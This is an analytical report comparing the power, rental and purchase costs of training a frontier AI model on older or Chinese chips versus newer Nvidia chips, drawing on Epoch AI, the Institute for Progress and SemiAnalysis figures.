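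| Chip | Grid power per chip (kW) | Power for the reference run (MW) | Energy over 100 days (GWh) | Bill at 8 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.86 | 400 | 960 | $77 million |
| Ascend 910C | 1.62 | 311 | 750 | $60 million |
| H100 | 1.47 | 215 | 515 | $41 million |
| B200 | 2.04 | 131 | 314 | $25 million |

Overheads roughly double the totals in every row and raise the A100s' extra electricity bill from $23 million to about $52 million. The power each chip type needs relative to the B200s changes little. The ratio rises from 2.9 to 3.0 for the A100s, stays at about 1.6 for the H100s, and rises the most for the 910C, from 2.1 to 2.4.

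Older chips may also be housed in older, less efficient data centers. At a PUE of 1.4, the A100s would need about 500 MW. Chips also draw power while waiting for a restart after a failure, and a cluster of 464,000 A100s would spend far more of its time waiting than one of 64,000 B200s.

### The CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published the best-known power comparison between a Chinese and an American system in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces the numbers:

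| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack (72 Blackwells) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in BF16 (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 |
| System power (kW) | 559 | 145 |
| Energy per operation at peak (pJ) | 1.87 | 0.81 |

The SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues gives inconsistent figures for Huawei's system. Its table lists 3.9 times the power of Nvidia's rack and 2.3 times the energy per operation, while its text gives 4.1 and 2.5 times. The subtitle puts the gap in energy per operation at 2.6 times.

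The 2.5 ratio probably comes from a revised power estimate. ChinaTalk uses 599.8 kW for one CloudMatrix, which is 4.1 times the rack's 145 kW, or 2.5 times after adjusting for speed. The ratios for memory bandwidth and memory capacity in the article's text also match 600 kW better than 559 kW. The 2.6 ratio would require about 630 kW, which none of these accounts give, so it may be left over from another draft. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives about 560 kW, but it also takes its comparison from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently confirm the number.

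The chips account for less than half of the CloudMatrix's power. Its 384 chips draw about 269 kW at their rated 700 W, leaving 290 kW for everything else, or about 760 W per chip. Nvidia's rack has a similar overhead of about 810 W per chip, counting its Blackwells at 1,200 W each. But a 910C performs less than a third as many FP16 operations per second as a Blackwell, so its overhead energy per operation is about three times as high.

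The gap also depends on the number format. Nvidia's rack reaches 360 PFLOP/s in FP8, while the 910C gets no speedup from that format, so the ratio doubles to about 4.6.

### Where power is plentiful

A developer with spare grid capacity pays for inefficient chips through a higher electricity bill, which low Chinese prices help limit. ChinaTalk uses an average industrial price of 6 cents per kWh in China and 9 cents in the United States, and Tom's Hardware reports 5.6 cents in some Chinese regions in 2025. At ChinaTalk's prices, electricity for the reference run would cost about $45 million on 910Cs in China and $28 million on B200s in the United States. The $17 million difference is small for a run of this size. One CloudMatrix, which ChinaTalk prices at about $8 million, would use about $90,000 of electricity in 100 days.

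The cost rises if the developer has to build the extra capacity. ChinaTalk puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. The 910Cs need 180 MW more than the B200s, which would cost about $1.1 billion to build at Chinese prices. This capacity would last about 15 years and serve many other runs, so a 100-day run's share would be about $20 million. That is similar to the difference in electricity cost.

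Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that chips, not power, limit AI in China. They wrote that since 2011 China had added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. ChinaTalk agrees and adds that many Chinese data centers sit idle, partly for lack of advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei, memory supply is the immediate limit on the company's output, and the performance of each chip will become the limit later in the decade.

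Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each one needed as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, the whole year's output would draw about 2.4 GW, a tiny fraction of the well over 1,000 GW of capacity on China's grid. An individual site can still run short of power because its grid connection has a limit.

### Where the megawatts are fixed

If a site can't get more power, using less efficient chips means a longer run or less output instead of higher spending. The reference run takes 100 days on B200s at a site with 131 MW. With only as many older chips as 131 MW could power, the same run would take 164 days on H100s, 237 on 910Cs and 305 on A100s.

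Older chips also take up power that newer chips could use more efficiently. Ten megawatts can run A100s that provide about 3.6 million TFLOP/s in FP16, or B200s that provide about 11 million. Running A100s that are already paid for is worthwhile if the power would otherwise go unused. If B200s could use that power instead, keeping the A100s running gives up about two-thirds of the computing capacity it could provide.

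ChinaTalk compares the AI systems that a 400 MW site could power. Cooling, ordinary processors and storage would leave 312 MW for AI systems, enough for 2,154 GB200 racks or 520 CloudMatrix systems. The GB200 racks would have 2.5 times the peak FP16 speed of the CloudMatrix systems. The site could instead hold about 236,000 H200s, which ChinaTalk concludes would come within 10% of the GB200 racks' usable speed.

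That result for the H200 is probably too favorable for pretraining. ChinaTalk assumes that memory bandwidth limits every chip's speed, at 200 operations per byte, but large matrix multiplications do far more operations per byte than that. Its claim that the H200s would have the higher peak also appears to use the H200's sparsity speed, which is double its dense speed. At dense speeds, the H200s reach 234,000 PFLOP/s, about 60% of the racks' 388,000.

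#### What Rubin changes

The newest generation of chips does more work with a fixed supply of power, but how much more depends on the type of work. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the same multiple for text generation, not training. The cloud company CoreWeave tested DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack, and Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own July 2026 tests of Blackwell racks.

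Rubin generated about twice as much text per megawatt as the B300 version of the rack when each user received up to 100 tokens per second. The ratio rose to about four at 200 tokens per second and 5.4 at 300, where the B300 could barely run the model. CoreWeave advertises a tenfold gain, but its baseline is a Blackwell rack running 2025 software. In August, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claimed still larger gains for AI agents, which also generate text.

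Peak speeds suggest a much smaller gain for pretraining. A Rubin does 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8 at 1,800 to 2,300 W, and a rack Blackwell does 5 PFLOP/s at 1,200 W, so Rubin is 1.8 to 2.3 times as efficient. In FP16 the two are about equally efficient, because Nvidia widened Rubin's arithmetic units only for FP8 and FP4. Nvidia claims that training takes a quarter as many Rubins as Blackwells. Since each Rubin draws 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power, that claim implies 2.1 to 2.7 times as much training per megawatt.

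For a developer deciding whether to power Blackwells or Rubins for pretraining, a factor of about two is therefore a better guide than 5.4. The gain could be larger for reinforcement learning, where models generate a lot of text. Rubin's advantage over much older chips is large either way. At rated power, Rubin in FP8 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per watt as an H100 in FP8 and 12 times as much as an A100, which has to use FP16.

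#### Power in the United States

Evidence that power limits American developers is strong but mostly qualitative. Chu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that some cloud companies and labs ran their chips below the rated maximum, partly because power was limited. ChinaTalk points to slow permitting and a grid that probably has to expand to keep up with data centers. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* calls power an "inescapable constraint", although the company benefits when customers replace old chips to save power.

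Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, while their speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because owners bought newer chips. A developer who stayed with one generation of chips would lose that improvement, and its power needs would grow about as fast as its computing speed. Pilz and colleagues expected the leading system to need 9 GW by June 2030 if the trends continued, and considered power the most likely obstacle to that growth.

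OpenAI's next training run would strain the power supply of most sites, even on new chips. If it uses 400,000 rack-scale Blackwell GPUs, it will need about 0.9 GW, three times what Colossus drew in March 2025. Matching their FP16 performance would take 3.2 million A100s, which would need about 2.8 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. At 2 kW each, they would draw about 12 GW, five times as much as Huawei's output for the year would. Many of them will go to the United States, which hosted about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data. Owners there have to find power for the new chips before they can spare any for old ones.

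## The total cost of a training run on older or weaker chips

Electricity is a small part of what a training run costs, and most of the rest is hardware. A weaker chip needs more hours to do the same training, but each hour is cheaper, because old chips sell and rent for less than new ones. The penalty in money combines the two effects:

**penalty in money = ratio of chip-hours × ratio of cost per chip-hour**

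In FP16, the reference run takes 7.2 A100 hours for every B200 hour. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress listed median rents of $11.00 an hour for a server with eight A100s and $35.40 for one with eight B200s, so an A100 hour costs 31% as much as a B200 hour. Renting A100s for the run therefore costs about 2.2 times as much as renting B200s.

Published estimates of the penalty run from about 1.2 to more than 10, because they cover different chips, number formats and kinds of price.

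### Older factories

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann built the earliest of these models in *AI Chips* (2020), a report for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, to estimate what the same chip would cost from each generation of factory. In it, a processed silicon wafer costs $16,988 at 5 nm and $9,346 at 7 nm, but the chip costs almost the same to make, $238 and $233. These figures imply about 71 chips per wafer at 5 nm and 40 at 7 nm, presumably because the same transistors take up more area on the older process. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* lists another $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, which brings the total for the 5 nm chip to $426.

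An older factory saves almost nothing, so the extra cost comes mainly from energy. Khan and Mann concluded that older AI chips use so much more electricity that overall costs and delays are at least ten times greater. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) also gives a factor of at least 10, over a chip's three-year life. But Khan counts every process of 16 nm or smaller as state of the art. That includes the 7 nm-class processes used for the A100 and Huawei's Ascend chips, so the factor of 10 doesn't apply to them.

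The energy argument also depends on the chip being cheap. A B200, with its share of servers and cooling, uses about $1,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kWh. That would exceed the price of a $426 chip within four months, but $426 is what a chip costs its designer, before the designer's profit. A Blackwell chip sells for roughly $40,000, and a year of electricity is less than 4% of that. Because buyers in 2026 pay so much for the chip, energy can no longer produce a tenfold penalty between recent generations.

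*Defying Moore* puts the effect of the factory much lower. Its model splits running time by what limits each operation. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, because designers can attach fast memory to chips from old factories too. If arithmetic limits 64% of the running time, memory bandwidth 26% and delays in fetching data 10%, the whole job speeds up by:

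**1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9**

The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is only a factor of 1.45. The result is very sensitive to the 64% figure, which comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018. Frontier pretraining with good software spends much less of its time waiting for memory. If arithmetic took 95% of the time and memory bandwidth 5%, the same formula would give a gain of a factor of nearly nine from 12 nm to 3 nm.

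### Freezing the hardware in 2020

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated what it would cost to keep up with frontier training using only chips from 2020, the year of the A100. Scharre assumed that the performance a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a trend that researchers had measured across 47 accelerators released between 2010 and 2023. A developer stuck with 2020 hardware then pays this penalty:

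**penalty = 2^(years since 2020 ÷ 2.1)**

Epoch AI has since published a faster rate. It divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The last column uses that rate in Scharre's formula.

| Year | Penalty, doubling every 2.1 years | Penalty, growth of 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
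| 2022 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| 2027 | 10.1 | 16.3 |

In Scharre's projection, a frontier model that costs $280 million to train in 2024 would cost a developer without new chips about $1 billion, and a $1.5 billion model in 2026 would cost more than $10 billion. Estimates of the penalty for 2027 vary widely because small differences in the growth rate compound. The uncertainty in Scharre's doubling time gives a penalty of 5 to 21 times, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36 to 66% a year, gives 9 to 35 times.

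Scharre calls the projection an upper bound, because China's own factories will improve and export controls will leak. But the projection also assumes that a developer can buy more old chips and make them work together without engineering problems, which makes the estimate too low.

The 49% rate is also weakly supported for the years since 2020. Epoch AI's data begin in 2023, and growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A longer comparison happens to give the same rate. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which works out to 49% a year over nine years.

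The A100, however, was unusually good value when it came out. In Epoch AI's figures, it delivers 0.65 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300, the best widely sold Nvidia chip of 2025, delivers 2.33 times. The A100's penalty against the GB300 was therefore about 3.6, compared with 5.2 on Scharre's curve and 7.3 on the faster curve. Epoch AI's average also includes Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, a price outside buyers couldn't get. For a developer choosing among Nvidia chips, a penalty of 16 is probably too high an estimate for 2027.

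### Pricing a whole cluster

The Institute for Progress compared chips much closer in age and priced complete clusters. It started from a B300 cluster in which servers account for 71% of the cost, the network between them for 19% and energy for 10%, based on Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters. It then scaled each part to match the same peak speed with another chip.

For the H200 in FP8, each B300 server's work takes 2.25 H200 servers:

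- **Servers.** An H200 server rents for 55% as much as a B300 server, so the servers cost 1.23 times as much.
- **Network.** The Institute assumes that every chip needs equally expensive network hardware, so the network costs 2.25 times as much.
- **Energy.** An H200 server draws 10.2 kW at most and a B300 server 15.1 kW, so energy costs 1.52 times as much.

Weighting by the three shares gives 1.45, which the Institute rounds to about 50% extra cost. If the B300s can train in FP4, they are three times as fast, and the same calculation gives 4.4. In that case, the Institute estimates that the H200's performance per dollar is about 20% of the B300's, so the H200 costs about five times as much for the same performance.

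The result also depends on the chip chosen for comparison. At the Institute's rental prices, the B200 is a better deal than the B300 for FP8 training, so the H200's penalty rises to about 1.6 when it is compared with the B200.

| Server with eight chips | Peak speed (PFLOP/s) | Rent per hour | Rent per PFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth per dollar of hourly rent (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 36 (FP8) | $41.24 | $1.15 | 1.6 |
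| B200 | 36 (FP8) | $35.40 | $0.98 | 1.8 |
| H200 | 16 (FP8) | $22.58 | $1.41 | 1.7 |
| A100 | 2.5 (FP16) | $11.00 | $4.40 | 1.5 |
| V100 (2017) | 1 (FP16) | $3.76 | $3.76 | 2.4 |

The Institute lists the A100 server at 5 PFLOP/s, which matches its speed with sparsity, so the table uses 2.5 PFLOP/s. With that correction, the Institute's method makes an A100 cluster about 3.0 times as expensive as a B300 cluster if both train in FP16, and 6.1 times if the B300s use FP8. Network cost makes up nearly half of the 6.1 and is probably overestimated, because older chips usually connect through slower, cheaper adapters.

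The last column of the table varies much less than the rent per PFLOP/s, and the oldest chip has the best figure in it. Rents seem to follow memory bandwidth more closely than arithmetic speed, probably because many customers rent chips to generate text. A developer who rents older chips for the generation part of reinforcement learning therefore pays little or nothing extra, as long as memory bandwidth is what limits the speed of generation.

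A cut-down chip can be almost as economical as the original if its price falls along with its speed. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an earlier report by the Institute for Progress, examined the B30A, a proposed half-size Blackwell with one logic die and four memory stacks. Matching a B300 cluster would take twice as many chips. The servers would cost 1.1 times as much, energy 0.8 times as much and the network twice as much, making the total cost 1.24 times that of the B300 cluster. Most of the extra cost comes from the network. These figures rely on press reports of the chip's specifications and price. The Trump administration decided against exporting the B30A.

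### Huawei's chips per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950DT will cost about $20,000, half the price it assumes for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 0.34 TFLOP/s per dollar in FP4 and the 950DT provides 0.10, a ratio of 3.4. In FP8, which more developers use for training, the ratio is 2.25. Both chips offer 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar, so the 950DT would cost no more for work limited by memory bandwidth. However, the 950DT has no authoritative price. At $30,000, the FP4 ratio would be about 5, and the 950DT would offer less memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

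Bandwidth is near parity partly because memory improved slowly in the past. Epoch AI's 2023 study *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth per chip doubled only about every four years. That pattern may be ending, since Rubin has 5.7 times the bandwidth of the H100, which came out four years earlier.

The Institute for Progress finds that the H200 does about 16% more arithmetic per dollar than the Ascend 910C, but it counts the 910C as an 8-bit chip. If the H200 trains in FP8 while the 910C stays in FP16, the H200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

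### Why the estimates disagree

Chip age explains much of the spread in these estimates. Khan and Mann's factor of 10 applies to factories more than five years behind, and Scharre's curve reaches 10 after seven years. The H200 uses the H100's 2022 logic die, which is only three years older than the B300. Scharre's formula gives 2.7 for a three-year gap, between the Institute's FP8 and FP4 results.

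The extra cost of using older chips also depends heavily on the number format. Epoch AI measures chips by total processing performance, which counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation. Comparing the cost of a fixed number of operations requires removing that weighting. At Epoch AI's prices, an operation on the A100 then costs about 2.7 times as much as an FP16 operation on the GB200, the rack version of the B200. The ratio doubles to 5.4 when the GB200 uses FP8, and reaches about 14 against a GB300 that trains entirely in FP4. With chip prices held fixed, the penalty grows with the developer's ability to train in shorter formats.

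Scharre's doubling time mostly leaves this effect out. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, use almost the same trend and note that the trend measures speed in 32-bit arithmetic, without the one-time gains from shorter formats. This may be one reason Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher.

The estimates above also use peak speeds, or speedups predicted by a formula. Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 would rise to 4.5 if an Ascend chip reached 30% utilization where a B300 reached 40%. Software can also make old chips faster. Fortune (2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who say that newer software makes the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. But a developer can count that gain when comparing it with a new chip only if the new chip's software has stopped improving, which is unlikely in its first years.

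### Buying chips for the reference run

If a developer has to buy hardware, the cost of a run should include a share of the purchase price equal to the share of the hardware's life that the run uses. The reference run needs 64,000 B200s in FP16, which cost $2.56 billion at an assumed $40,000 each. If that cost is spread evenly over four years, a 100-day run accounts for about $175 million.

Chips also need servers, a network and a building. According to the Institute for Progress, a server with eight H200s costs about ten times as much as one H200, so the rest of the server adds 25% to the price of the chips. For the network, Cottier and colleagues add 23% of the servers' cost. For the building, the table uses the construction cost from the section on electricity, $10 million per megawatt, spread over 15 years. The H100s cost $26,000 each, Epoch AI's price for 2025.

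| Cost of 100 days ($ million) | 64,000 B200s, bought | 146,000 H100s, bought | 146,000 H100s, already owned | 464,000 A100s, already owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 175 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of the servers | 44 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 50 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Electricity | 25 | 41 | 41 | 77 |
| Building | 24 | 39 | 39 | 73 |
| Total | 318 | 480 | 80 | 150 |

The hardware figures come to about $40,000 per H100, including its server and network. Pilz and colleagues give a similar estimate for xAI's Colossus, putting its hardware at $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 Hopper chips.

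A developer who buys H100s pays about 1.5 times as much as one who buys B200s. This matches the Institute's result for the H200 in FP8, although the Institute used different prices and a different leading-edge chip. If both chips train in FP8 at the same utilization, both totals halve and the ratio stays at 1.5.

Huawei's 910C appears cheaper. The run needs 192,000 of them in FP16, which would fill 500 CloudMatrix systems. At ChinaTalk's figure of $8 million per system, hardware would cost about $274 million for the 100 days. Electricity and buildings at Chinese prices bring the total to about $350 million, only 10% more than the B200s. But if the 910C reaches 30% utilization instead of 40%, the total rises to about $470 million, roughly three times the cost of B200s that train in FP8. The system price also excludes the network that would connect the 500 systems. A developer might not be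 able to get that many chips at any price.

All of these totals depend on how long chips stay useful. Writing the B200s off over three years raises their chip cost from $175 million to $234 million, while writing them off over six years lowers it to $117 million. Fortune reports that the investor Michael Burry accuses large technology companies of writing chips off over too long a period, and that he estimates they will understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated, partly because demand for answering users' requests keeps old chips in use.

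Cottier and colleagues instead assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value every year as better chips appear. Most of the loss then falls in the first years, so the first 100 days of B200s cost about $226 million instead of $175 million.

The yearly share also does not show how much cash a developer needs at the start. The 64,000 B200s with their servers and network cost about $3.9 billion. The table leaves out interest on that sum, which at 8% would be $86 million over 100 days. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4, whose hardware cost about $800 million to acquire, while the final run used only $40 million of hardware and energy. A developer who already owns old chips avoids the purchase.

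### Using chips already paid for

Money already spent on a chip shouldn't affect whether to use it now. If the A100s are already installed and idle, the run's added cost is mainly electricity. They would use about $52 million more electricity than B200s, but the B200 chips, servers and network would cost $269 million for the same period.

This advantage shrinks once competitors train in FP8. Using 32,000 B200s for the run costs about $159 million, including hardware. Electricity and buildings alone for the A100s still cost about $150 million. A developer with an empty building would pay only the $77 million for electricity.

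The A100 total is also a minimum, because 464,000 chips are unlikely to be in one cluster. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $12,600 per A100. If a new network to connect the chips cost 23% of the original servers' price, the owner would pay about $1.7 billion up front. Spread over four years of use, that would add $115 million for the 100-day run and bring its cost to about $265 million. The run would also lose most of its time if every failure forced a full restart.

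#### What the chips could earn instead

Training on chips a developer already owns is cheap only if nobody else would pay for them. At the Institute's rent of about $1.38 per chip-hour, renting out the A100s would bring in about $1.5 billion during the run. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82 an hour for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200. At those prices, renting out the 146,000 H100s would bring in about $990 million, while renting the 64,000 B200s would cost about $565 million. An owner who could do both would therefore save about $425 million.

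If the developer can buy B200s and house them alongside its old chips, using the A100s is cheaper only if the developer could otherwise rent them out for less than about 29 cents an hour, a fifth of the quoted rent. For H100s the threshold is about 91 cents, a third of the quoted rent.

Quoted rents overstate what an owner could earn, because renting out 464,000 A100s at once would push the price down and some would sit idle between customers. The thresholds leave room for large errors of this kind. The market has moved far from what Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule would predict. By that rule, a six-year-old A100 would be worth about $1,800, which it would earn back in less than two months at $1.38 an hour.

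Rents for old chips rose during 2026 because new ones were scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents that spring, and its price history shows on-demand H100s sold out from February through April. CNAS (2026) also found that American AI companies could not get enough chips.

Rents for the newest chips rose faster than rents for older ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median on-demand rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the A100 and H100, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Older chips therefore seem to have become cheaper relative to new ones, which lowers the extra cost of training on them for developers who rent, though part of the change may come from a different mix of chips on offer.

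A developer that owns older chips and can't buy or rent B200s has no cheaper way to do the run, so it must choose between training on the old chips and using them for something else. The run is justified only if the new model is worth at least as much as the rent the developer gives up.

### Staff and experiments

Staff are the largest cost that the table leaves out. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while energy made up 2 to 6%. Those models came out between 2020 and 2023, and staff probably make up a smaller share of the cost of runs that use far more computing.

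Weaker chips add to this cost because engineers have to rewrite kernels, reduce the traffic between chips and find faults. Cottier and colleagues put median pay at about $330,000 a year, so 100 extra engineers for a year would cost $33 million, about a tenth of the cost of the reference run on new B200s. For a run a hundredth of the size, the same team would cost ten times as much as the computing. A small developer may therefore lose more money from difficult software than from slow arithmetic.

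The final run is only part of the computing that goes into a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. If all of that work runs on the same chips, its cost rises by the same proportion, and the extra $162 million for buying H100s instead of B200s becomes roughly $190 million to $650 million over the whole project.

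### Counting each penalty once

The penalties in chips, power and money overlap, so multiplying them together greatly overstates the total cost. A training run on A100s needs 7.2 times as many chips as one on B200s in FP16, and 3.0 times as much power. The power figure already includes the extra chips, so multiplying the two to get 22 counts those chips twice.

Several other figures contain more than their names suggest:

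- The Institute's 50% for the H200 already includes the extra network and energy.
- Cloud rent normally covers electricity, the building and the network, so an owner who charges the run for lost rent shouldn't add those costs again.
- DeepSeek's measured utilization of 43.7% already includes whatever its slow links cost.

The roughly sixfold gap in tokens per second per chip between DeepSeek-V3's H800s and Pangu Ultra MoE's Ascend chips already includes the effects of lower utilization and the number format. Multiplying it by 4/3 for utilization and by 2 for the format would count both effects twice and give a factor of 16.

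A safer method is to calculate the chip-hours first, from achieved speed and the share of time the cluster is running, and then price each chip-hour once. Failures belong in the first step if the utilization figure covers only the time when the cluster is running. With Llama 3's failure rate and a full restart after every failure, the B200 cluster would train for 78% of the time and finish in about 128 days, while the H100 cluster would train for 58% of the time and finish in about 172 days. Buying and running the chips would cost about $410 million for the B200s and $830 million for the H100s, so the H100 run would go from 1.5 to 2.0 times the cost of the B200 run. Restarting only the part of the cluster that failed would recover much of the difference.

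## How far installed older chips can replace new ones

A developer who already owns enough idle H100s can do the reference run for about $80 million, a quarter of what it costs on newly bought B200s. But few developers own that many in one place, and older chips make up a shrinking share of the world's computing.

### The installed stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of the chips that the five largest designers have sold. It counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million H100e. Nvidia made about two-thirds of that, or roughly 10 million. The Institute for Progress has a breakdown of Nvidia's share by generation:

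| Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025 | Number | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 | 3.56 million | 3.56 million | 33% |
| H20 | 1.46 million | 0.22 million | 2% |
| Blackwell | 3.1 million | 7.05 million | 65% |

The Institute probably undercounts Hopper. It assumes that Hopper made up a fifth of Nvidia's 2025 production, but Epoch AI found that Blackwell had reached only about 70% of sales by April and that H100 and H200 sales rose again the next quarter. Half a million extra H100s would raise Hopper's share from 35% to 38%. Most of Epoch AI's estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of two, and none of them subtracts retired chips.

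Sales in 2026 matter much more than these errors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100e that year, counting the B300 at its FP4 speed. At FP8 speeds, the same shipments would equal roughly 17 million H100e, assuming they are all B300s and Rubins. Either way, Hopper's share of Nvidia's cumulative computing power falls to between 11 and 14% by the end of 2026. Epoch AI had found earlier that a chip generation tends to drop below half of that total about four years after its introduction, but Hopper took about three.

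A100s are harder to count. In the same earlier analysis, Hopper chips made up 77% of Nvidia's total. If that share describes late 2024, all older chips together came to roughly 1 million H100e, or at most about 3 million A100s. The reference run needs 464,000 A100s, so the world has enough for several such runs. But that is more than twice the number of chips at xAI's Colossus 1 site, so probably no single site has enough for one.

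Blackwell will soon count as an older chip. Once Rubin is on general sale, the stock of older chips will grow from under 5 million H100e to more than 20 million. Blackwell will also be a better older chip than the H100 is now, because it can compute in FP4 and comes in 72-chip domains. In FP8, though, a Rubin is almost four times as fast as a B200.

### Sites with enough Hoppers for the reference run

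The reference run needs 146,000 H100s in FP16 or 73,000 in FP8. *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers, gives the sizes of the largest Hopper clusters. The last two columns show how long each cluster would need for the run at 40% utilization.

| Cluster | Hopper chips | Days in FP16 | Days in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 73 | 37 |
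| Meta | 100,000 | 146 | 73 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Goodyear | 100,000 | 146 | 73 |
| Oracle | 65,536 | 223 | 111 |
| Tesla Cortex | 50,000 | 293 | 146 |

Only Colossus 1 could finish training within 100 days in FP16. In FP8, Meta's cluster and the one at Goodyear could too, and Oracle's would miss by eleven days. Some owners don't disclose their clusters, so there are more candidates than these, but they are probably still just a few very rich companies. Such companies have the easiest access to new chips, so they have the least need to train on old ones.

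Colossus 1, the best-documented mixed fleet, has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells are 13% of the chips but raised the site's computing power by 38%, from 200,000 to 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. In February 2025, before the Blackwells arrived, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, so Hoppers can work together in the numbers the reference run needs. xAI did not say how efficiently they ran.

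In May 2026 the site's owner, now called SpaceXAI, agreed to let Anthropic use all of it while SpaceXAI built up a second site, Colossus 2, on Blackwells. A frontier developer was willing to rent a fleet that is mostly Hoppers, which is good evidence that such chips are still valuable, but not that Anthropic trains new models on them. It could equally have rented the site to serve users or run experiments.

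### How long older chips stay in frontier use

The Institute for Progress and Epoch AI both found that recent chip generations stayed in use for frontier training for about four years. Epoch AI found that individual designs lasted between 2.3 and 4.5 years, so even if the H100 matched the longest, its use in frontier training would end in the spring of 2027. Across all notable models, rather than only the largest, the median time in use was closer to two years.

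Much of the Institute's evidence that Hopper was still a frontier chip is already out of date. In December 2025, Hoppers were the main chips in 18 of the 20 largest documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, and the Institute knew of no published model trained on Blackwells. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwells. Colossus 1 set the record for the largest AI data center in 2024 and again in February 2025. At least nine sites in Epoch AI's data are now larger, and the record size has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Epoch AI's list includes sites built on Google's and Amazon's own chips, which the Institute's count of GPU clusters left out, so the two can't be compared exactly.

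The Institute wrote that Nvidia's move to roughly one generation a year would probably shorten the frontier life of future chips, but the four-year rule looks about right for Hopper.

Chips stay in use much longer in research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 15,327 papers citing the A100, about the same as a year earlier, against 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for the Blackwell family. The number citing the V100, released in 2017, fell 34%. These counts lag behind purchases and don't reflect how many chips each paper used, but they suggest that six-year-old chips are still commonly used for experiments.

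### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is China's best-documented large site using Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it held 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, reporting Epoch AI's study, gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, inferred how much power the buildings can use, and then used Huawei's sales to infer the chips. The sizes of the electrical substation and backup generators gave a similar estimate of power.

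Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put SpaceXAI's site of the same name at 1.11 million H100e in August, which makes Horinger about 7% as large. A newer Epoch AI ranking puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, which lowers that figure to 5.5%. Epoch AI also estimates that Horinger cost about 2.5 times as much per H100e, $79,000 compared with $32,000.

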